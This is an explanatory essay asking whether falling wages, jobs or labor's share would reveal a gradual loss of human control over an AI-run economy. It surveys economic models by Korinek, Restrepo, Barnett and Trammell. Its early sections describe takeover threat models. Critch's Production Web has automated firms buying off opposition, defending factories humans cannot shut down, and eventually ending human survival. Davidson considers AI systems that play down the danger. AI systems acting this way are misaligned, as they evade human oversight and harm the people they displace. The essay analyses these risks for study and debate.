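# Would wages and employment reveal a loss of human control over AI-run industry?

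## The claim that prosperity could hide a loss of control, and the reply that wages and jobs would reveal it

Some AI risk researchers think that people could lose control of the economy without any sudden takeover by machines. Companies would hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time, because those that did so would outcompete the rest. This would eventually lead to AI-run industry, in which AI systems make most of firms' decisions about production, trading and investment. Along the way, people would lose control, meaning their ability to direct, redirect or stop what the economy produces.

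These researchers add that growth and cheap goods could hide the loss of control (the masking claim). Skeptics answer that it could not stay hidden, because wages would fall, jobs would disappear, prices would shift or inequality would widen, and voters would react (the visibility reply). Both sides can grant that AI will become very capable. They disagree about what an economy run by AI would look like to the people living in it, and how those people would respond to what they saw.

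### The Production Web

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021) presented an early version of the claim that prosperity could hide a loss of control in a fictional story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff for them. Firms that hold back fall behind, and soon automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities trade mostly with one another. Critch calls this network the Production Web, and it can run without input from anyone outside it. By the time people understand that its objectives do not include their survival, they cannot stop the factories, which are too well defended and which they depend on for basic needs.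 Farmland, drinking water and oxygen slowly dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

Before that ending, a government statistician would find little to report. Software and robots replace nearly all the workers at these firms, but the workers leave with "very generous retirement packages". The firms sell a great wealth of goods at very low prices. Courts cannot help, because American antitrust law relies largely on the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company's conduct mainly by whether it harms consumers, above all through higher prices. Firms that sell so much at such low prices easily pass that test. They also stop using banks and pay each other in digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace the payments through bank records, and some of the activity would presumably never appear in the national accounts.

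In a faster, more extreme version of the story, an automated organization that has grown rich on the stock market starts giving away solar-powered houses, and by the end of the first year it builds 100,000 a day. At first it hires about 100,000 carpenters, which raises employment in the trade. Robots then replace them, again with generous severance, so they have little reason to protest. The free houses push down house prices, which would normally anger homeowners, so many of them receive cars, yachts or a second house to keep them from lobbying regulators.

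The story shows that the masking claim is coherent, but it is weak evidence that anything like this would happen, because Critch stipulates the firms' generosity. Firms under as much competitive pressure to cut costs as those in the story have no obvious reason to retire their staff on generous terms. They do give away houses to buy off opposition, but that motive lasts only while people can still obstruct them. Critch seems to accept this, since the companies' activities benefit humanity less and less once they no longer need to appease anyone. Living standards in the story therefore fall after control has been lost, and anyone who argues that wages and jobs would reveal the loss has to rule out that order of events.

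### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue for the idea in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of the paper better known as "Gradual Disempowerment". They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, though this is easier to overlook, because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. They argue that if that need disappears, so does the incentive to look after people, even if each AI system does what its developer intended.

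The paper warns that economic growth could hide a shift of economic power away from people. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay as wealthy or become wealthier but their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich.

To illustrate a relative loss, suppose people direct 90 units of spending in an economy of 100. The economy then grows to 500, and people direct 150. They are two-thirds richer and nobody has become poorer, but their share of spending has fallen from 90% to 30%.

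The claim that prosperity could hide a loss of control concerns relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would be hard to miss, since people would notice that they could not afford food. The dispute is therefore about whether relative disempowerment would change any figure that people watch, and whether it would become absolute before anyone acted.

### Living well and being in control

A retired woman lives in an excellent care home while her children manage her money. She eats well, her room is warm, and her savings grow, so she would score well on any survey of living standards. But she does not choose the menu or the investments, and no one will ask her before putting the family house up for sale. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, makes a similar comparison with kings who became figureheads and stayed comfortable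 but had little room to act.

The royal example also supports the other side, because English kings lost their power openly. A reader made this point in a comment on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the more detailed critiques of the paper. Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed.

A different objection is that people never had control in the first place. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in charge. He is right if control means that somebody is steering, but human control in the sense used here requires much less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Cowen in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes it as the combined effect of many human decisions, very unequally weighted, together with the ability to change or replace a system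 that fails people badly enough. The woman in the care home has lost that ability, even if her children are kind.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* explains why counting how much work AI does would not measure the loss of control. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have lost their say, or they may simply be getting more done. That leaves ordinary economic statistics as the natural place to look.

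### The basic measures

The real wage is pay adjusted for consumer prices, so it can rise without anyone getting a raise. If pay stays flat and prices fall by 20%, each paycheck buys 25% more. This is why very cheap goods matter so much to the claim that prosperity could hide a loss of control.

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, including benefits. The rest is mostly capital income, which is the dividends, interest, rent and profit that people receive for owning things. BlueDot Impact's *gradual disempowerment summary*, a teaching text on AI risk, puts the labor share at about 60%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures in which the American labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), using another official series, finds a decline of about 19% from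 the peak in 1960. The two declines are closer than they look, because the 19% is a proportion of the starting value. Measured the same way, the drop of 9.4 percentage points after 1987 is about 14%.

People often run the real wage and the labor share together, and they can move in opposite directions. The link between them is simple:

labor share = average pay per worker ÷ average output per worker

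Suppose a worker produces 100 and earns 60, measured in the same prices, so labor's share of output is 60%. New machines raise output to 150 and pay to 75. The worker is now 25% better off, but labor's share has fallen to 50%. According to two recent economic models, AI could plausibly have this effect. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise and the labor share falls across the range of assumptions its authors consider realistic, because output grows faster than pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages while lowering labor's share, though it allows that wages in some sectors could fall and inequality could grow.

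The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who don't have a job. The employment-to-population ratio is the share of all adults who have one. The difference matters if people who lose their jobs take Critch's generous retirement packages and stop looking for work. Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 600 work and 25 are looking for work, so unemployment is 4%. Automation then removes 200 jobs. If all 200 people look for new ones, unemployment rises to 36%. If they all retire, it rises only to about 6%. The employment-to-population ratio falls from 60% to 40% in both cases.

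### The visibility reply in four premises

No single author has set out in full the reply that wages and jobs would reveal a loss of control. The version below is reconstructed from several critics, who emphasize different parts of it and might not accept the whole.

1. Displacing humans from industry moves wages, employment, prices or inequality.
2. Nothing cancels those movements.
3. People notice them and object.
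4. The objection restores human control, and does so in time.

The argument needs all four. If any one fails, people could lose control without the economy giving them a warning they could use.

Skeptics and their opponents largely agree that displacement would change some economic measure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers that does not side with the skeptics, describes how wages could collapse. If companies can add AI workers faster than factories and infrastructure, labor of every kind becomes plentiful relative to everything it works with, each extra worker adds less, and pay drops. The survey cites estimates by Matthew Barnett of roughly a one-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century, possibly while the economy grows by 25% a year or more. These are rough guesses, but a collapse on that scale would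 be obvious. Davidson, a skeptic, also expects that people will eventually stop earning wages and that ownership of the economy will become highly concentrated, which would show up as inequality.

The premise is easy to satisfy because only one of four things has to change. It is harder to meet the next requirement, that people notice the change and mind it. Workers feel a pay cut at once, but when labor's share of income falls while paychecks grow, mostly economists discuss it.

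The skeptics' arguments begin to conflict on whether anything would cancel out the movements in wages and jobs. Davidson argues that losing wages need not disempower humanity, since people will still own capital, AI systems can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns at more than 50% and distribute the proceeds. If all of that works, household incomes hold up and voters never get the warning that falling incomes were supposed to give them. Davidson replies that people in such a world still hold the money and so have not lost power. The disagreement is then about whether owning an asset or receiving a payment amounts to directing what the economy does, since a person can own savings, as the care home resident does, without directing how they are used.

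Cheaper goods could likewise make up for lower pay, at least for households that spend most of their income on things AI can make plentiful, rather than on things it can't, such as land.

Davidson argues that people would notice and object to a gradual loss of control because they could study it as it unfolded, with AI to help, whereas a coup or a sudden AI takeover might be over before anyone understood it. Davidson adds that if everyone faced real deprivation, everyone would have an enormous incentive to stop the process. This seems right about absolute disempowerment but is much less clear about relative disempowerment. Davidson also tries to build the best case for the opposing view. In that case, the people who could intervene fail to do so partly because they are not going to die, which leaves them with weak selfish reasons to act. They also come to prefer AI systems that play down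 the danger. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected, though still less likely than an outright seizure of power by AI or by a small group of people.

The final premise is the most demanding, because people could win compensation without winning back control. Cowen expects that people will never lose that much control, because cheap copies of AI models will spread the technology widely, leaving "lots of checks and balances" and plenty of human ownership. He also doubts that AI systems would collude against people. Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't depend on collusion. People, companies and governments each hand over decisions because any that refuse will lose to rivals that don't, and spreading AI more widely only adds competitors. Strikes and rebellions have worked partly because the system needed people to turn up for work, and AI-run industry would not need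 them. In one of Critch's versions, countries also compete to host the automated firms. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the Production Web down, but the governments find no way to do it short of civil war with the firms and everyone who depends on them.

Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when people die from the earlier moment when they no longer have any way out. He quotes an estimate by the researcher known as davidad that puts the loss of any way out 1 to 5 years away and the deaths 10 to 20 years away. Nobody has a good method for producing such numbers, and these date from early 2025, but the gap between them matters for the reply that wages and jobs would reveal a loss of control. If wages and jobs hold up until several years after people have lost the means to intervene, voters could see both collapse, and be furious about it, when it is too late to act.

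## Wages: when automation makes them collapse and when they hold up

Pay can rise for some workers when machines take over industry, though the simplest argument that the economy would reveal a loss of control assumes that it must fall. A person whose job a machine can do for less must accept lower pay or leave. But when machines make most things cheap and plentiful, the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. A builder who gets plans, permits and bricks almost instantly can finish more houses in a year, and earns more, until a machine can do the building too.

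Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the worry about pay with some economic history. Before the Industrial Revolution land was scarce, and population grew until an extra worker added only enough to survive on. Afterward technology and capital grew much faster than population. Labor became the scarce ingredient, and output in advanced countries rose about twentyfold, taking wages with it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can do, would end that scarcity. Korinek writes output in such an economy as

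Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labor and M is the AI systems and robots that can replace it. Because L and M appear as a sum, adding a machine affects pay just as adding a worker would.

### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what could happen to wages as AI advances toward AGI. It breaks work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to perform them, from adding up a spreadsheet, which takes almost none, to walking over rough ground, which takes a lot. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that limit keeps rising. People do the rest. The tasks also depend on each other, so a shortage of one holds back output even if the others are plentiful.

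Each step of automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds the same number of people into fewer tasks, which makes each person's work less valuable. For a given stock of capital, the gain from higher output is larger at first and the loss from crowding is larger later, so wages rise and then fall.

Wages can fall steeply. In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines do 91%. The paper's formula implies that output grows by more than a quarter as wages fall. At the lowest point, 9% of tasks still need a person, but there are more than enough people to do them. The surplus workers compete directly with machines,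 so a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital.

Investment works against this because new capital gives people more to work with and makes labor scarce again. Pay therefore depends on whether automation or investment moves faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The fraction of tasks that need people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
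| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, but some always need people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the paper's model, a collapse means that wages fall to a floor of 0.5 in the model's units. The starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, so workers lose nearly two-thirds of their original pay. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages stay at that floor while the economy settles into growth of 18% a year.

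The two AGI scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity because the brain's computing capacity is limited. Machines eventually reach that maximum, and wages then collapse no matter how much people save and invest. If there is always harder work for people to do, wages can rise forever, provided automation is slow enough. With the paper's parameters, wages eventually collapse if the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks by more than 18% a year, even though some human tasks always remain.

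The same parameters suggest that wages may be a poor warning of danger. In the long run, wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, when the human fraction shrinks by 9% a year. Speeding up automation from today's pace to that rate would therefore make wages rise rapidly for a while, but doubling the rate again would stop their growth.

### Whether people will always have harder work to do

Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that Kulveit and colleagues' only chart of the process in "Gradual Disempowerment" follows the baseline AGI scenario. The chart therefore relies on the assumption that human work has a maximum complexity. One reason to doubt this is that people keep inventing jobs, and many of today's professions are narrow versions of what people would once have called a scribe or a philosopher.

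Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. The new job would be no harder for a machine that could already do each of those things.

Nottingham also relays the objection that high human wages are themselves a reason to automate. The more a firm pays for the last tasks that machines can't do, the more it stands to gain from a machine that can. Korinek and Suh take the pace of automation as given, so their model leaves out this pressure. The pressure makes the rising-wage scenario less likely, though a strong motive to automate a task does not make it possible. Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these would keep wages growing.

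A small change to the model weakens the optimistic case more. If production also needs something that investment can't create, such as minerals, and the owners of that input receive 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Investment slows because each new machine has fewer minerals to work with, while automation continues at the same pace.

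But that simulation leaves out general technological progress. In a separate extension, Korinek and Suh let machines also do research, which raises the return to every input, including labor. Wages then depend on whether discovery can outpace scarcity.

### Pay below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall this far in the long run. The argument assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work and jobs that don't exist yet, that investment can't expand some essential input, such as land, and that there is a limit to how much technology can improve.

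The size of the effect depends heavily on what grows along with AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

output = technology × labor^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, so pay is proportional to

technology × capital^0.3 × land^0.1 ÷ labor^0.4

If AI multiplies the effective workforce by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by 21%. With land fixed and technology unchanged, labor and capital would both have to grow a thousandfold to halve wages, and doubling productivity would offset that fall.

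A fast collapse therefore requires AI to multiply much faster than the things it works with. This is plausible for a while, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railroad network that fast. But Barnett calls this version of the argument imprecise, since AI would also help build infrastructure and invent better technology. Barnett thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years even after companies widely deploy AGI.

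The long-run case for a wage collapse rests on physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore slow eventually, and after that each additional machine makes land and energy scarcer. In a human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labor becomes scarce again. Machines remove that floor because they can keep running as long as their output pays for their energy, and they may need less energy than a person to produce the same output.

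Some economists object that people will always have a comparative advantage, meaning something they are relatively best at, even if machines are better at everything. Barnett seems right to reply that comparative advantage guarantees only that people and machines can gain by trading. It does not set the wage, so people could have jobs that don't pay enough to buy the food they need.

The long-run argument gives little reason to expect a warning that voters could use. It concerns the level wages reach once innovation has nearly stopped, which could be centuries after people have lost control. The calculation above may understate the fall in wages, because it assumes that landowners always receive a tenth of income. They could receive much more if land became the main limit on growth.

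### Pay tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), reaches a very different conclusion about wages from similar assumptions about AI. The paper assumes that either a person or a computer can do any piece of work. The computer may need an enormous amount of compute (the computing capacity that AI systems run on), but the amount is finite for every job, and the world's supply of compute keeps growing.

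Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and literature, is valued by people but doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. If the supply of novels never changed, output could still grow and the price of a novel would not rise without limit.

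Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose people made all the deliveries while AI ran the factories. The number of people is roughly fixed but compute can grow, so undelivered goods would pile up. An extra unit of compute would then be worth far more if used for deliveries than for making more goods. Firms would therefore move some compute to deliveries, even if people were still relatively better at deliveries than at anything else.

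Once compute does part of every essential job, a worker's contribution has a simple measure. If replacing a worker takes 50 units of compute, then employing the worker frees those 50 units for use elsewhere. The economy behaves as though it had one pool of resources, made up of its actual compute plus the compute that its workers save. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. It follows, if all work is bottleneck work, that

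Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is compute, H is human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is now the output that one unit of compute produces.

Before AGI, machines and people multiply each other's output, so a better-equipped worker produces more and can earn more. After AGI, their contributions only add together. A worker saves 50 units of compute whether the economy has a thousand other units or a billion, and so earns the same in either case.

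Take A = 1, so that Y = Q + H, and fix human work at 100.

| Compute (Q) | Output (Y) | Total wages | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold and nobody takes a pay cut. A statistician who looked only at payrolls would see no change at all.

People doing supplementary work can't keep earning more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. For example, if people did all the live music and musicians' wages rose above that cost, firms would replace them.

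Restrepo's figures also give a rough idea of how much computing capacity would have to grow for labor's share to reach a half in this model. The world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second in early 2023, and estimates for a human brain run from 10^16 to 10^18, so the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Labor's share reaches a half when they match eight billion, which would take 16 to 23 doublings of capacity. The number of doublings could be much lower, because AI may need far less computing power than a whole brain to do most jobs.

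### Whether workers end up better off

Restrepo goes further and shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI, and produce what they used to produce. They would earn their old wages there, so employers in a competitive market would have to match those wages.

The argument fails if the workers need anything that the AI economy also uses. A farming community that left to live as before would have to outbid data centers for land and electricity. Restrepo acknowledges this weakness, which Barnett also presses, but answers that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources too. People as a group would therefore gain, but those who rent their land rather than own it might not.

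Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, point out that it compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation, whereas workers today live in a partly automated economy and may have more to lose.

Extending the earlier example shows this. Suppose 100 workers do two equally important jobs, harvesting and delivery, and output is twice the square root of the amount harvested times the amount delivered. With 50 people in each job, output is 100 and so are total wages. Then 400 units of compute arrive, along with software that can harvest but can't deliver. All 100 workers move to delivery, output rises to 400, and total wages double to 200 because delivery is now the scarce job. Finally, AI learns to deliver. Output rises to 500, consistent with Y = Q + H, and total wages drop back to 100.

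Restrepo's guarantee holds throughout, since wages never fall below 100. But workers who were employed in the middle period have since seen their pay halve, while the economy grew by a quarter. Consistent with this, Thompson and colleagues cite historical evidence that wages tend to fall when automation mainly takes over the most expert parts of a job.

They also question whether workers would keep earning what they add to output. If AI made its owners rich enough to dominate politics, those owners might change the rules that set pay. Wages could then fall as a result of lost power, too late to serve as a useful warning.

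Thompson and colleagues' remaining doubts concern the supply of compute, which Restrepo takes as given. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Thompson and colleagues still think the transition could be slow. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than automation for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halves every year. That estimate dates from 2024 and covers only computer vision, so it is weak evidence about office work.

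### Gradual and sudden pay cuts

Pay in the example fell from 200 to 100 because plenty of compute was already available when AI learned to deliver. Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition. In such a transition, firms adopt each new ability as soon as it exists, employment in the affected task falls at once, and pay can jump up or down. When AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their pay always drops, because they lose the premium they earned for being the only ones who could do it.

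Automation affects wages differently if compute is the scarce input. Firms may know how to automate deliveries, but they have better uses for their compute. They switch only when drivers' wages have risen to match the cost of the compute that would replace them, so the switch itself doesn't lower drivers' pay. Total wages rise throughout this compute-binding transition. Pay in particular occupations still falls at times as machines take over the easier tasks, but these declines are gradual and temporary.

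Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because tasks vary widely in how much computing they need and how quickly the software improves. Workers whose jobs AI couldn't yet do would earn large premiums while others took sudden cuts, so averages would be misleading. Korinek and Suh find an extreme version of this when they allow for different skills, with a shrinking group of superstars earning more and more while most other workers lose out. Average pay could then keep rising for some time while a typical worker's pay fell, so median wages would give the earlier warning.

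### Why pay and labor's share can move in opposite directions

Two 2026 papers show when smaller amounts of automation raise pay while lowering labor's share of income. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, this depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap AI for labor. An elasticity of 2 means that if labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI, firms use about 2% more AI per worker.

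In the paper's model, more AI lowers labor's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3 (1 divided by ordinary capital's share of income, which is about a third). Between those thresholds, wages rise while labor's share falls. At the paper's assumed elasticity of 2, with hours and ordinary capital held fixed, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, so labor's share falls by about 1%.

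The paper treats a wage cut as unlikely because published estimates of the elasticity of substitution run from about 0.4 to 1.3. But most of those estimates are below 1, and at that level more AI would raise labor's share. They are also based on how firms substituted ordinary capital for workers in the past. AI that can do everything a person can do is a perfect substitute, so the elasticity would be infinite, and the paper finds that wages can fall as the elasticity approaches that limit. The estimates are reassuring about AI as a tool, but they are little evidence about industry that AI could run by itself.

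*Resolving the automation paradox* asks whether automation lowers wages more by shrinking labor's share of output than it raises them by increasing output per hour. For any given amount of capital per worker, wages peak at some labor share, and the paper estimates that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are all still above that share. In the American data, a 1% fall in labor's share, say from 60% to 59.4%, goes with a 2.4% rise in wages. By this estimate, the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

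That result depends on why labor's share falls. If firms take a larger share because they face less competition, wages should drop, according to the paper. Wages must also fall eventually if labor's share keeps shrinking while capital per worker stays the same. They could therefore collapse even after seventy years in which they rose as labor's share fell, and that experience could teach voters to ignore the share until the collapse arrives.

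### When wages would give a warning

Falling wages would be an early warning if automation outpaced investment. In Korinek and Suh's steep example, pay starts to fall while people still do 17% of tasks. The economy can't run without those tasks, so workers would still have leverage if they refused to do them. But in the bout-of-automation scenario, pay begins to recover around year 9. A government could then dismiss the earlier crash as a false alarm, even though machines would still be doing most of the work they had taken over.

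Falling wages would be a late warning if pay held up until AI learned the last essential jobs. In Restrepo's algorithm-binding transition, workers lose their wage premium and their bargaining power at the same moment, when firms stop needing them. Barnett's long-run wage collapse would come even later, after a period of rising wages in which firms could already run without people.

When compute is the binding constraint during the transition, total wages never fall, so they give no warning of a loss of human control. The claim that wages can mask such a loss depends on this case. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI economy nobody would miss them, even though their pay would be as high as ever.

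None of these models includes who makes decisions inside firms, so even a clear fall in wages would not show that humans had lost control. Pay could collapse while elected governments and human shareholders firmly controlled the machines. Steady pay is also ambiguous, because it can have different causes. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages keep rising because people still do work that nothing else can do. Labor's share of income does distinguish that scenario from Restrepo's economy, since it slips slightly in the first and falls toward zero in the second.

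## Labor's share of income: whether it must fall when machines run industry

Wages can hold up while workers become unnecessary, so labor's share of income looks like a better warning sign. That share falls toward zero in most models of full automation, including Restrepo's. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of their paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the same even if people stay well off on investments or public payments. If they are right, anyone could follow the process in quarterly government statistics.

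Labor's share of income works as a sign of lost human control only if it falls when machines take over industry and holds up otherwise. But the share could stay high after machines take over, and it has already fallen a long way with people still in control.

### Work that people value because a person does it

The usual reason for expecting labor's share to fall is that if machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income. The economist Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that this does not necessarily follow, because some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that part of their value comes from a person providing them. For example, some concertgoers want to hear a human cellist even if a robot could play perfectly. Trammell's earlier essay with Dwarkesh Patel, "Capital in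 the 22nd Century", had assumed full automation.

To show how much this could matter, Trammell writes a person's satisfaction as

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of goods that machines provide and L is the amount of human work. The first part climbs toward 10 as K grows but never passes it, and the second climbs toward 1. These tastes hardly favor people. Machines alone can bring someone to 10 out of a possible 11, and the first bit of what they provide is worth ten times as much as the first bit of human work.

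Spending, however, depends on what a little more of each would add. An extra unit of machine goods adds 10e^−K and an extra unit of human work adds e^−L. Market prices settle in proportion to those two amounts, because otherwise buyers could gain by switching from one to the other. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives

labor's share of spending = L × e^−L ÷ (L × e^−L + 10K × e^−K)

Now fix L at 1, since the number of people doesn't grow with the number of machines, and let K rise.

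| Machine goods (K) | Value of an extra unit | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human work | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

The quantity of machine goods doubles between the last two rows, but their price falls by a factor of about 150, so people spend almost nothing on them. Human work then supplies only about 6% of people's satisfaction but takes 99% of their money. Similarly, households can't live without tap water but spend little on it. The exact formula doesn't matter much either. Labor's share heads toward 100% whenever there is a limit to the satisfaction that machines can provide.

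Human work is also a luxury in this model. At the prices that go with K = 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget would buy only machine goods, while someone enormously rich would spend about five-sixths of their money on human work. So as people in general get richer, that also pushes up labor's share.

Standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility because they treat everything produced as a single "output" that people can either consume or invest. Labor then keeps a large share only if a shortage of workers limits the production of machines as much as it limits the staging of concerts. Trammell models investment and consumption separately, so that robots build more robots without human help and people contribute only to what other people consume.

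The labor share would be useless as a warning in such an economy. Nearly all income would go to singers, athletes and waiters, while machines ran every mine, factory and power station. If the singers went on strike, the power stations would keep running. People would still have some influence as customers, but they would have lost the leverage that comes from being needed at work, even with the official labor share at a record high.

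### Why the share would probably fall anyway

Trammell does not expect this, because human work isn't the only thing that stays scarce as machines multiply. Minerals, natural beaches, antiques, cleared flight paths for private jets, and anything under patent also stay scarce. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP. If a sector that small could come to dominate the economy, mining is as plausible a candidate as the arts.

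Other goods keep their value because people use them to compete, even if no human workers are involved in supplying them. Suppose a company's sales depend on its share of all advertising. If every company doubles its advertising, each advertisement is worth half as much, so total spending on advertising stays the same. Lawsuits may be different, because at some point more lawyers stop affecting the verdict. In war, by contrast, if the largest force always wins, an extra military robot is worth as much to a country with a billion of them as to one with a thousand, and military spending could grow until it dominates the economy.

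Time is a more direct problem for the cellist, since an evening at a concert uses up the evening. Trammell illustrates this with a second formula:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human performances and N is the quality of what machines offer. An hour with human performers is worth 1, and an hour with machines is worth N(1 − e^−K). If K is 1 and N is 1.5, the machine hour is worth 0.95, so people spend all their time with human performers (L = 1). If N rises to 2, the machine hour is worth 1.26, and people wouldn't attend a human concert even if it were free (L = 0). Real audiences like variety and wouldn't switch all at once, but the example shows that being scarce does not protect workers when their customers prefer what machines offer.

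Trammell's last major argument is that people keep inventing new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Trammell also cites work by Joachim Hubmer on the United States, where machinery has become cheaper relative to consumer goods and richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive things. Both trends should have raised labor's share of income, but it fell because companies kept finding new uses for capital.

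This argument seems the most convincing, though it is less certain once AI can imitate nearly anything except being human. Trammell concedes that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch far stronger computers, and that even enormous research effort might never produce entertainment people prefer to human champions.

Labor's share could also stay above zero without helping most workers. It could settle below 5%, or a few star entertainers could earn enough to keep the total share fairly high while everyone else's pay shrinks as a fraction of the economy. Superstars could hold up average pay in much the same way.

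### Physical work as a bottleneck

Human work might instead keep its share because machines can't replace it. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) extends Restrepo's model to include an old observation from robotics that tasks people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, often take far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as logic.

In Bara's example, output is the square root of thinking work times physical work, so production needs both. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking work, and the supply of compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the thinking work after 11.5 years, and labor's share drops from 100% to 50%, where it stays for about eighty years. Around year 92 there is enough compute to automate the physical work too, and labor's share falls toward zero.

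In this example, physical bottlenecks therefore delay the fall in labor's share but don't prevent it. The share stays positive permanently only if some essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of compute, or if compute stops growing before machines can do that task. The delay also depends heavily on the assumptions. If compute doubled every year, machines would take over the physical work in about 27 years instead of 92, and better robot software would shorten the delay further.

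The steady 50% in the middle comes from the square-root formula, which fixes in advance the share of income that goes to each kind of work. Suppose people kept all the physical work while compute grew without limit. Labor's share would still fall toward zero if plentiful thinking could easily make up for a shortage of physical work, but it would rise toward 100% if thinking could hardly make up for it.

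While a bottleneck like this lasted, a high labor share would reflect real bargaining power, because industry would stop without the people who wire buildings and repair pumps. Labor's share could be just as high with Trammell's singers, but they would not have that power.

### A record low in an economy that people run

The American figures show the opposite kind of error. Labor's share of output in American business was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau's index of labor's share, in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), fell another 0.7% in the third quarter.

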